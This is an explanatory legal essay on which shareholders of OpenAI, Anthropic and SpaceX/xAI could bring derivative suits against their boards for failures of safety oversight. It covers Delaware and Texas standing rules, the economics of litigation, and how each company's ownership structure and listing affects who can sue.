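# Who Could Sue the Boards of Privately Held Frontier AI Developers

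## Derivative suits, the duty of oversight and the three companies

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on a company's behalf, usually against the company's directors. If the suit succeeds, any money recovered goes to the company. In the United States, derivative suits are the main private remedy for a breach of the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system for monitoring the company's major risks and to respond to the warnings it produces.

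The question of who could bring such a suit arises for three American developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok chatbot. At the start of 2026, all three were privately held. Their shares did not trade on a stock exchange, and their owners were mostly founders, employees, investment funds and large business partners. Lawyers who specialise in suing boards usually find their clients among the public shareholders of listed companies. Without such shareholders, the duty of oversight may have gone unenforced, depending partly on legal rules and partly on who has enough to gain from suing.

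### Whose claim it is and where the money goes

In law, a company is a person separate from its shareholders. If its directors ignore a danger and the company then pays fines or loses customers, the company has suffered the loss and owns the claim. Deciding whether to pursue a claim is part of managing the business, and Delaware's corporation statute gives that power to the board. But a board is unlikely to sue one of its own members, or an executive it appointed and supervises, as Gelter (2011) explains in *Why do Shareholder Derivative Suits Remain Rare in Continental Europe?* A derivative suit lets a shareholder bring the company's claim instead. It began as a combination of two suits, in which the shareholder asked a court to compel the company to act and then pressed the company's claim against the wrongdoer. Gelter describes the device as a safety valve and argues that, without it,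 enforcement would be very unlikely unless new management took over and had no reason to protect the old.

Shareholders can also sue directly, for harm to themselves. To distinguish the two kinds of suit, Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. This test comes from a 2004 decision, *Tooley* (reproduced on Open Casebook). If a board cheats shareholders of a fair price in a merger, for example, the loss is their own and they can sue directly, often as a class. But if the stock falls because the company had to pay for a disaster, shareholders have lost only through the company and must sue derivatively. Oversight claims are nearly always derivative.

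A recovery in a derivative suit goes to the company, and shareholders gain only if it raises the value of their shares. Every shareholder benefits from such an increase, including those who opposed the suit and any defendants who own stock.

Derivative suits are a sizeable minority of American shareholder litigation. Gelter cites a count of Delaware cases from 1998 and 1999 alleging breach of directors' and officers' duties: 137 were derivative suits, 824 were class actions and 87 were individual direct suits. In Britain, researchers found only 26 suits against directors from 2004 to 2006. In Germany, only three minor derivative cases had come to light by 2011 under the rules as reformed in 2005.

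Gelter explains the gap in economic terms. Suing becomes attractive only when several conditions all hold. He examines minimum shareholdings, the allocation of legal costs, shareholders' access to information and limits on whom they may sue. He compares countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Delaware law meets most of these conditions for the shareholders of an ordinary listed company, but a privately held Delaware company can fail several of them.

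### The duty of oversight

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, framed the duty of oversight in its 1996 *Caremark* decision, and lawyers still call suits over it Caremark claims. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and controlling major risks, or if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings.

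Both forms require bad faith. The plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The distinction also determines whether directors can be made to pay damages, because Delaware allows a company's charter to exempt them from damages for careless decisions but not for bad faith. Charters commonly include this exemption.

The Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* illustrates the first form. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular practice of discussing it and no procedure for bringing managers' reports of contamination to the directors. The court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was central to a company whose only business was ice cream. Blue Bell was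 not listed on a stock market, so the case shows that directors of private companies owe the duty too, and that a shareholder of such a company can enforce it.

An AI developer's board would resemble Blue Bell's if it had no committee on the hazards of the company's models and received no regular reports about them. The second form would fit a board that received its own safety staff's findings of a serious danger and knowingly did nothing about them. A claim would be harder to win against a board that read the findings, debated them and released the model anyway, because Delaware judges normally defer to such decisions. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to treat a failure to foresee business risk as a failure of oversight. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the danger that the directors ignored also involved breaking the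 law.

How far courts would extend the duty to AI is unsettled. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. There have been many public warnings about AI. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported the resignation from Anthropic of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But a plaintiff would have to prove what reached the board, and a social media post is not evidence of that.

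Before trial, the plaintiff must also satisfy the demand requirement by asking the board to bring the suit or showing with specific facts that asking would be futile. Courts usually uphold a board's refusal, so plaintiffs in oversight cases nearly always argue futility. Since a 2021 decision about Facebook's board, *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg*, Delaware courts have asked whether each director gained personally from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained that way or faces such liability. The shareholder may go ahead without asking the board if at least half the directors meet any of these conditions.

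In an oversight case, the likelihood that directors are liable depends on whether they acted in bad faith. The plaintiff therefore has to make out much of the case in the complaint, before being able to compel the other side to produce evidence. Most of the useful facts are in board minutes and internal reports, and a shareholder who cannot inspect those will struggle to proceed.

### Who pays for a suit

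A contested derivative suit can last for years and cost millions of dollars. Consider a shareholder who would have to pay for one alone. Let s be the fraction of the company that the shareholder owns, p the chance of success and R the amount the company would recover. Let c be the cost of the suit, and r the loss to the shareholder from retaliation or from a damaged relationship with the company. Suing makes financial sense only if

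s·p·R > c + r

The left side is the shareholder's expected gain. With probability p, the company receives R, and the shareholder's part of that is s·R. The right side does not shrink in proportion to the holding, because the shareholder bears the whole cost and any retaliation, while every other shareholder gets part of the benefit for free.

A hypothetical example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a cautious figure for this group, and a suit costing $5 million has a one in ten chance of recovering $500 million. That recovery would be roughly double the $237.5 million for which Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX in 2021, which insurers paid.

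| Value of holding | Share of the company (s) | Expected gain (s·p·R) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.00001% | $5 |
| $1 million | 0.0001% | $50 |
| $100 million | 0.01% | $5,000 |
| $10 billion | 1% | $500,000 |
| $100 billion | 10% | $5 million |

An employee with $1 million in stock would spend $5 million for an expected return of $50. A fund with $10 billion at stake would expect to recover a tenth of what it spent. On these figures, a shareholder breaks even only by owning a tenth of the company, and only if r is zero. Small shareholders would still expect to lose money under more optimistic assumptions. If the chance of success doubles, the break-even holding falls to 5%, which is still $50 billion.

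The size of these companies makes the problem worse, because the amount a suit can recover depends largely on the directors' insurance and personal wealth, which do not rise in step with the company's market value. At a company worth $10 billion, a $1 million holding would be a hundred times larger as a share of the company, and the expected gain from the same suit would be $5,000, which is still far too little to pay a lawyer.

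R covers only what the company recovers, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the company has to pay for it and can then reclaim the money from its directors. This may leave out most of the damage from a risk whose victims would mostly be outsiders. The condition also assumes that the shareholder sues for money. A shareholder who wants a safer company for its own sake might sue at a loss, if they could afford to.

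In American practice, a law firm solves the small holder's problem by taking on c. It finances the case, and the shareholder serves as the named plaintiff. The firm earns a fee only if the suit succeeds. The fee comes out of the recovery or, if the suit benefits the company by changing how it is run, from the company itself. A court has to approve the fee. In 2012 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $300 million, or 15% of the recovery, in a derivative suit over a mining company's purchase of a business from its own controlling shareholder. Each side in American litigation also normally pays its own lawyers, so a shareholder who loses does not owe the directors' legal bills. Gelter surveys explanations for the scarcity of derivative suits in continental Europe, including the rule that the loser pays and the absence of contingency fees.

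If the lawyers' share of the recovery is f, the firm will take the case when f·p·R > c. With f at 20%, the illustrative suit offers the firm an expected $10 million for an outlay of $5 million, which is a reasonable investment. The shareholder no longer pays c, and the shareholder's own condition becomes

s·p·(1 − f)·R > r

For the employee with $1 million in stock, the left side is $40, so the decision depends on r. A pension fund that owns a listed company's shares among thousands of others has no relationship with that company to lose. Its r is close to zero, so $40 is enough reason to sign the papers. An employee who might lose a promotion, or a place in the next sale of private shares, faces a loss thousands of times greater than the gain. A supplier that might lose a contract is in a similar position, on a larger scale.

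Lawyers can therefore fill the gap only where they find a willing shareholder with a low r. Such shareholders are easy to find at a listed company, because anyone can buy shares without the company's consent. At a private company, almost every shareholder got their shares through a tie to the business, such as a job or a funding round, so a law firm with a sound claim and the money to pursue it may still have no client.

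A well-known weakness of the fee system is that it gives law firms that depend on settlements a reason to file weak suits for their nuisance value. Courts and legislatures have built the demand requirement and the rules on standing (the legal right to bring a suit) partly to screen out these suits. The shortage of clients at private companies also stops weak suits, which critics of shareholder litigation might welcome, but it stops strong claims about grave risks just as surely.

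### Corporate form and ownership of the three companies

Of the three developers, only OpenAI is still privately held. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Anthropic listed in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Delaware | Delaware | Texas, through its parent SpaceX |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Public benefit corporation | Part of an ordinary business corporation |
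| Main classes of owner | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors, current and former employees | Public shareholders, business partners, earlier investors, founders and employees | Musk, public shareholders, and earlier investors and employees of SpaceX and xAI |
| Status in early December 2026 | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | In SpaceX since 2 February 2026; SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 |

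**OpenAI.** OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and Delaware then stated that it did not object. The company completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, and its chair announced it that day in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

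The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) identifies OpenAI Group as a Delaware entity, so Delaware law governs the duties its directors owe it.

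According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% when that transaction closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, along with a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. New funding rounds dilute these percentages. On the illustrative figures above, only a stake about as large as the Foundation's or Microsoft's would justify paying for a suit alone. Even a 27% owner would not sue alone if r exceeded $8.5 million.

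The way OpenAI divides responsibilities between its two boards complicates an oversight claim. The Safety and Security Committee supervises safety practices throughout the organisation, including at OpenAI Group, but it is a committee of the Foundation, which is a nonprofit and has no shareholders. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. At the time of the restructuring, all the other Foundation directors were to sit on both boards. Shareholders of OpenAI Group could try to sue the Group's directors on the Group's behalf, but they would probably have no such claim against Kolter because he is not a Group director.

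OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, disclosed that the company had filed draft listing papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company said it might wait to list because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety as a reason, as Estrada reported. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was still trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.

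**Anthropic** is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Lawyers call this the balancing duty. It is separate from the duty of oversight, which concerns whether directors watch for danger at all.

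Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock. Only two of them carry any right to the company's money:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote a share.
- Class N generally has no vote. Its holders are mainly strategic investors, meaning shareholders that are also suppliers, customers or business partners of the company.
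- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board.
- Class F is a single share, which a company of the seven co-founders holds. It has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

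For anyone who owns only Class T, F or E shares, s is zero, so the financial condition for suing can never be met. The trustees are in that position, so they would have to sue for the sake of the company's purpose. They also have the simpler option of removing the directors they elected.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft listing papers. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, and the company's value exceeded $2 trillion at one point that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion Class A shares sold for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Class N stock at the same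 price in a private sale.

The buyers in those two sales differ sharply in r. The seven companies have commercial dealings with Anthropic to protect, while the public offering opened the company to shareholders who may have no other connection with it. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for such shareholders as clients.

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023, and it has since been through two mergers. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings, on 2 February 2026. All of these businesses were already under common control.

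A shareholder who wants to challenge how directors oversee Grok must now bring the claim against SpaceX's board. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 (Fortune, 2026), and its bylaws bar anyone with less than 3% of the shares from bringing a derivative suit. The Delaware decisions on oversight do not bind Texas courts. Texas law also generally requires a plaintiff suing the directors of a listed company to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Since the merger, AI has been one SpaceX business alongside rockets and satellites. SpaceX's directors therefore have more room to argue that their attention was properly elsewhere than the directors of Blue Bell, which had one product and one overriding risk.

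SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. It ended its first day with a market value of around $2.2 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *What to Know About SpaceX's Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, and Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. Musk had about 85% of the votes shortly before the offering.

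Gelter's exception, in which new management sues its predecessors, depends on a change of control. Outside shareholders at the three companies cannot vote in a board that would sue the old one. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. At Anthropic, the trust chooses most of the board and the founders' company controls the election of the rest. At SpaceX, Musk controls the election of the whole board. Outside shareholders who want the company's claim brought against the wishes of whoever is in control therefore have to bring it themselves.

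## Which holders have the legal right to sue

An outside shareholder who is willing to sue an AI company's directors must also have standing. Delaware courts will hear a derivative suit only from someone who owned stock when the directors did wrong and who holds it until the case ends. Many people with money in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI fail one of those two requirements, and some who believe they bought shares never became shareholders.

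### Owning stock when the wrong occurred

Under the contemporaneous ownership rule in section 327 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the plaintiff must state in the complaint that he or she "was a stockholder of the corporation at the time of the transaction" at issue, or that the stock later "devolved upon such stockholder by operation of law". A holding of one share is large enough for an oversight claim.

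Delaware's legislature enacted the rule in 1945, and the courts understand it as a way to stop people from buying shares in order to sue over something the company has already done. The exception for stock that arrives by operation of law is narrow. In a letter to the lawyers in *SDF Funding LLC, et al. v. Stanley B. Fry, et al* (2021), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery listed decisions that had found standing for people who inherited shares or received them through a stock dividend or corporate reorganisation. Another decision found standing for a wife whose husband had to transfer stock to her under a separation agreement. McCormick noted that Delaware courts have never defined the exception satisfactorily but have applied it where stock passes by a mechanical or automatic legal process. Someone who chooses to buy shares cannot use the exception, even if the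 seller had held them for years.

McCormick wrote in the same letter that the rule was "not my favorite doctrine", and she was persuaded by a colleague's argument that it lacks justification. One defence of the rule is that a buyer who knows about a scandal pays less for the shares and so loses nothing. This defence doesn't fit oversight failures well, because they tend to stay hidden in board papers until something goes wrong. Someone who buys before then pays full price and still cannot sue.

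### Keeping the stock until the case ends

The continuous ownership rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984). In July 1981 Harry Lewis, a shareholder of the oil company Conoco, sued its directors and officers over contracts that promised nine senior employees an estimated $5 million if, among other triggers, outsiders bought a fifth of the company. By the end of September Conoco had merged into a subsidiary of the chemical company Du Pont, and Lewis held Du Pont shares instead.

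The court held that Lewis could not continue the suit because the claim had been Conoco's property and had passed to the surviving subsidiary in the merger, along with everything else Conoco owned. Lewis argued that this would leave the wrong without a remedy. The court answered that the subsidiary was free to pursue the claim, although the subsidiary had joined in asking for the suit's dismissal.

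The rule covers anyone who stops being a shareholder, "whether by reason of a merger or for any other reason". In a tender offer, holders may sell private shares with the company's approval. An OpenAI employee who sells every share in one loses any derivative claim, including one already in court. Selling most of the shares but keeping a few does not end the claim.

The court recognised two exceptions for mergers. A plaintiff keeps standing if the merger was itself a fraud, carried out to get rid of the claim, or if it was really a reorganisation that left the plaintiff's ownership of the business unchanged, as when a company places itself under a new holding company. Neither exception is easy to use. In 2004 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to overrule *Lewis v. Anderson* and also rejected a shareholder's claim that the merger of two mining companies, Kinross and Amax Gold, was fraudulently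 structured to end her suit.

### Which interests count as stock

AI companies have raised money and paid staff in many forms, and only some of them make the holder a stockholder.

| Interest | Standing to bring a derivative suit |
|---|---|
| Common or preferred shares, voting or non-voting | Yes, for wrongs that occurred while the holder owned them |
| Unexercised options | None before exercise; afterwards, only for later wrongs |
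| Unvested stock units | None before the company issues the shares; afterwards, only for later wrongs |
| Convertible notes | None before conversion; afterwards, only for later wrongs |
| Interests in a special purpose vehicle | None for the investor; the vehicle may sue if it is a valid stockholder |
| Shares bought without the company's required consent | None |

Section 327 does not distinguish between classes of stock. In a 1969 case that McCormick discusses, a woman had moved her common stock into a holding company, which then sued. The judge said that any defect in the holding company's standing could be cured by adding her as a plaintiff, because she still owned preferred stock. By the same reasoning, holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares should have standing. Under the statute's wording, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust should also have standing through its Class T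 shares, even though they give it no right to the company's money. A court might still doubt whether a plaintiff with no financial stake could properly represent shareholders who have one.

**Options and stock units.** A plaintiff can sue directors for breach of duty only if the directors owe the plaintiff that duty. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must therefore be a stockholder, as the Court of Chancery explained in *In re SmileDirectClub, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2021). Options and stock units are not yet stock. An option is a contract to buy shares at a set price, and a stock unit is a company's promise to deliver shares later if the employee meets certain conditions. By contrast, a company issues restricted stock at the outset but can take the shares back if the employee leaves early.

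The delay matters most for employees whose units turn into shares only when the company lists. They may have worked there for years, but if they held no other shares, they were not stockholders before the listing. Exercising an option does not help an employee sue over earlier wrongs either, because it is a purchase, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as a transfer by operation of law.

**Convertible notes** are loans that can turn into shares. In *Leung v. Schuler*, a 2000 Delaware case that the Court of Chancery reviewed in its SmileDirectClub opinion, half of an investor's notes converted into stock automatically after a merger. Before the conversion, the acquiring company's board had secretly approved issuing shares to insiders. The investor had standing only because the company issued those shares after he became a stockholder.

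**Special purpose vehicles** hold shares in one company for investors who want exposure to it. Delaware treats this arrangement strictly, as the SDF case shows. In 1999, Stuart Feldman invested $1 million in a company called Flashpoint through a limited liability company (LLC) that he wholly owned. In 2015 he moved the stock to another of his LLCs, SDF, which had no standing to sue over anything that happened before the move. Feldman asked the court to disregard both LLCs and treat him as the stockholder, since he had been the real investor all along. The court refused, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies Contemporaneous Ownership Requirement*.

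If the sole owner of a company cannot sue over shares the company holds, one of several hundred investors in a vehicle holding OpenAI shares is unlikely to be able to. The vehicle's manager could sue in its name, but the manager decides whether to. In contrast, Delaware courts treat investors who hold listed shares through a broker as stockholders with the right to sue, even though the company's register lists the broker or its nominee. They treat the beneficiary of stock held by a trustee the same way.

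**Transfers without consent.** Both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted sales of their private stock. OpenAI (2025) warned that any transfer made without its written consent is void, and listed sales of interests in special purpose vehicles, digital tokens and forward contracts (agreements to hand over shares later) among the offers that break its rules. Anthropic (2026), in a notice that predates its listing, declared unapproved transfers void and barred special purpose vehicles from acquiring its stock. It warned that a buyer in such a sale would have no stockholder rights.

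Many buyers may not own the shares they paid for. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, and that people and even institutions might wrongly think they owned its shares. If a transfer is void, the seller is presumably still the stockholder and still has standing, despite having taken the buyer's money. But the seller has good reason to keep quiet about the sale, and OpenAI has also warned that a breach may invalidate the underlying equity.

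A director who owns no shares in a Delaware company cannot sue fellow directors on its behalf. Richard Schoon, a director of the private Delaware company Troy Corporation, owned none of its shares and tried to bring such a suit. He argued before the Delaware Supreme Court that his duty to the company should give him the same right to sue as a stockholder. In 2008 the court declined to extend standing to directors because it saw no complete failure of justice that would require it. A director of OpenAI Group or Anthropic who thought the rest of the board was ignoring a danger would have to own shares to sue on the company's behalf, or find a stockholder to do so.

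### OpenAI before October 2025

Until its restructuring, OpenAI had no ordinary shares for most of its staff to own. The board of a nonprofit corporation had the final say over the whole organisation. Because the nonprofit had no stockholders, nobody could bring a stockholder's derivative suit against its board, however badly it oversaw safety. State attorneys general could still take a different kind of enforcement action.

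The business was in an LLC controlled by the nonprofit, and staff held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of any future profits. Section 327 does not govern LLCs. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires the plaintiff to be a member of the LLC or an assignee, meaning someone to whom a member has transferred an interest, both when suing and when the wrong occurred. As with stock, there is an exception for an interest that passes by operation of law, and the act adds one for an interest that passes under the LLC's agreement.

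Delaware's Supreme Court applied this test literally in *CML V v. Bax* (2011). In 2007, CML lent money to JetDirect, a private jet company organised as an LLC, whose board already knew of serious deficiencies in its internal accounting systems (Potter Anderson, *CML V, LLC v. Bax*). CML tried to sue derivatively as a creditor, which Delaware law would have allowed if JetDirect had been an insolvent corporation. The court held that the LLC statute is "clear, unequivocal and exclusive" (quoted in Delaware Litigation, *Supreme Court Affirms Creditors Have No Right to Derivative Suit*, 2011) and that a creditor who is neither a member nor an assignee has no standing.

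Whether an OpenAI employee could sue therefore depended on what the units legally were. If the LLC agreement made their holders members, they could in principle sue the managers. If the units were only a contractual promise of money, their holders were closer to CML, and the courts would have dismissed their claims against the managers. Units in a separate holding entity would have added another step, because the claim would have belonged to the operating company beneath it. Even a member might have had little to enforce, because Delaware lets an LLC agreement restrict or remove managers' fiduciary duties, which a corporation's charter cannot do to the same extent.

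After the restructuring, the business had stockholders in the usual sense, but they probably did not gain a clear right to sue over earlier failures, because OpenAI Group had no stockholders when those failures occurred. A former unit holder could cite Delaware decisions that allowed suits by people who received their stock through a reorganisation or had owned shares in a predecessor. Someone who first invested after the restructuring could not make that argument.

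### Claims from before the xAI merger

Suppose that xAI's directors knowingly ignored a serious danger in January 2026, the month before SpaceX acquired the company. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX stock in the merger, so if Delaware law applied, they would lose standing to pursue an ordinary derivative suit under *Lewis v. Anderson*. A 2013 opinion on Justia describes how shareholders of Countrywide, a mortgage lender, lost standing this way when it merged into a subsidiary of Bank of America. The exception for reorganisations would probably not help xAI's shareholders because, although Musk controlled both companies, they exchanged shares in an AI company for a smaller fraction of a much broader one.

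A shareholder of a parent company may also be able to reach the claim through a double derivative suit, which is brought over a wrong done to the parent's subsidiary. The leading Delaware case also involves Bank of America, which bought Merrill Lynch in a stock-for-stock merger. Merrill shareholders had already sued Merrill's directors and officers. A federal court in New York dismissed the shareholders' cases but left them free to try again. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Lambrecht v. O'Neal* (2010) explains that the court then asked the Delaware Supreme Court what the shareholders would need to show.

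The defendants argued that the plaintiffs could sue only if, at the time of Merrill's alleged failures, they had owned Bank of America stock and Bank of America had owned Merrill. Almost no one could have met those conditions, and the court rejected both. Once Bank of America owned all of Merrill, it had the power to make Merrill sue its former directors. A Bank of America shareholder who sues double derivatively is enforcing that power. Because the power arose only with the merger, the shareholder needs to own the parent's stock only when suing. Merrill's former shareholders had met that condition by receiving Bank of America shares. Lewis had received Du Pont shares in the same way, but he was trying to continue his old suit on Conoco's behalf. Shareholders who receive only cash in a merger cannot sue double derivatively because they have no stock in the parent.

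Former stockholders may still be able to sue directly over the merger, for example by showing that the price included nothing for a valuable claim that the buyer would not pursue. Morris James' *Chancery Upholds Claims Post-Merger*, a note on a 2023 decision, treats this right as separate from the two exceptions in *Lewis v. Anderson*.

xAI's former holders seem to be in a similar factual position to Merrill's, and their case might even be stronger in one respect. Bank of America's board could independently weigh a claim against Merrill's old management, whereas Musk led xAI before the merger and controls the election of SpaceX's board. In Delaware, Musk's roles would help the holders argue that asking SpaceX's board to sue would have been futile.

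SpaceX is a Texas company, and xAI was a Nevada one. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation, so Nevada law would decide what xAI's directors owed the company, and Texas law would decide who may sue on SpaceX's behalf. Nevada has a contemporaneous ownership rule much like Delaware's, but Nevada makes directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. It is open to argument whether the bad faith that Delaware's test requires amounts to intentional misconduct in Nevada.

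Texas law requires the plaintiff to have been a shareholder at the time of the "act or omission" complained of. That wording suits an oversight failure better than Delaware's reference to a transaction. But Texas has no futility exception to the demand requirement, so a shareholder must first ask the board in writing to sue and then normally wait 90 days. The Texas Supreme Court accepted a double derivative suit in *Sneed v. Webre* (2015), but the parent there was a closely held company with a handful of owners, so the court's reasoning may not extend to SpaceX. SpaceX's 3% threshold for derivative suits would probably apply as well, and probably few of xAI's former investors came near it.

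This assumes that xAI still exists as a subsidiary. If SpaceX has absorbed it, the claim belongs directly to SpaceX. The former xAI holders would then have to answer the objection that they were not SpaceX shareholders in January, perhaps by arguing that the merger transferred their stock by operation of law.

### An oversight failure in July 2026

Suppose that in July 2026, after the xAI merger and before Anthropic's listing, the directors of all three companies receive a grave warning from their own safety staff and knowingly do nothing about it. The episode ends that month, and the public learns of it in early December. The following holders would have standing to sue.

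| | Could sue in December 2026 | Could not sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation, Microsoft, and any other investors and employees who owned OpenAI Group stock in July and still own some | Holders of only options, unvested units or interests in special purpose vehicles; investors who first bought stock after July |
| Anthropic | Founders, employees, funds and business partners who owned stock in July and still own some; probably the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Buyers in the November offering and on Nasdaq since, unless they also owned stock in July |
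| xAI, through SpaceX | Holders who meet the 3% threshold and owned SpaceX stock in July, including through the merger or the June listing | Everyone below the threshold; holders who first bought stock after July |

The public could already buy SpaceX stock in July, so its outside investors pass the contemporaneous ownership test, but their holdings are too small for them to sue. At Anthropic, the law sets no minimum holding for an oversight claim, but investors who bought in the November offering became stockholders about four months too late to pass the ownership test.

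The SmileDirectClub ruling would make it hard for investors to sue on a company's behalf over a board decision made before they bought their shares. SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners, went public in September 2019 at $23 a share. It used more than $696 million of the proceeds to buy out insiders at $21.85 a share, on a day when the stock traded at no more than $19. Two investors who had bought shares on 12 September, four days before the payments, sued on the company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case because the board had fixed the terms before the offering. The relevant date was when the directors made the decision, not when the company carried it out by making the payments. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling for the same reasons in *In re SmileDirectClub, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2022).

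Those investors could at least point to a payment made after they became stockholders. In the July example, the directors' wrongdoing ended before the offering, so buying a share in the offering gave no right to sue over it, whether the share was new or old. Anthropic priced an offering of 980 million shares, of which existing stockholders were selling about 23.6 million. A buyer of one of those older shares did not acquire the seller's right to sue over July, because a purchase is not a transfer by operation of law. A seller who has no stock left also loses that right.

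A November buyer would do better to argue that the failure had continued. Delaware courts have found standing where a board approved a deal before the plaintiffs owned stock but changed its terms afterwards, though the SmileDirectClub court wanted such exceptions to be rare. The argument might suit an oversight failure, which has no terms to fix on a particular day. If Anthropic's directors were still ignoring the warning after 19 November, a buyer could sue over what they did from then on. The buyer probably could not recover for harm that had its cause in July, even if it arrived later, because courts date a wrong by the directors' conduct, not its effects. A model released in July might do damage in 2027, and the new shareholders would then bear part of the loss without being able to bring the company's claim.

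Buyers in a public offering can sue directly if the prospectus misled them, as the Court of Chancery noted when it dismissed the SmileDirectClub suit. But such a case is about what the company told investors, and a board could have neglected a danger even if the prospectus contained no false statement. Any damages would go to the investors, often at the company's expense.

For wrongs before the listing, Anthropic's potential plaintiffs are the same founders, staff, funds and business partners as when it was private. Apart from inheritances and similar transfers, their number can only fall, because anyone who buys their shares on the public market has no standing to sue over those earlier wrongs. Delaware courts normally allow about three years to bring such a claim, which would put the deadline for the July example in the summer of 2029, and early investors and employees have strong reasons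 to sell well before then. Public shareholders will be able to sue over failures that occur while they own stock, so the shortage of plaintiffs affects only claims about the company's private years. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, people who first buy its stock then will be unable to sue derivatively over anything its directors did in 2026.

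## Minimum shareholdings and what a stock market listing changes

In Delaware, one share is enough to bring an oversight claim, provided the plaintiff owned it at the right time. But Delaware sets a minimum shareholding for one kind of suit against public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Texas lets a company set a minimum for every derivative suit. Because of these rules, the listings of Anthropic and SpaceX had almost opposite effects on who can sue.

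### Delaware's minimum for balancing claims

Under Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national securities exchange, the plaintiffs need only 2% of the shares or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less. The two amounts are equal at a company worth $100 million, so the $2 million threshold applies at any listed company worth more than that.

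Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so a 2% stake was worth $30 billion. Because Anthropic is listed, a plaintiff needs only $2 million of stock, one 15,000th as much. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price, or about 22,500 at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

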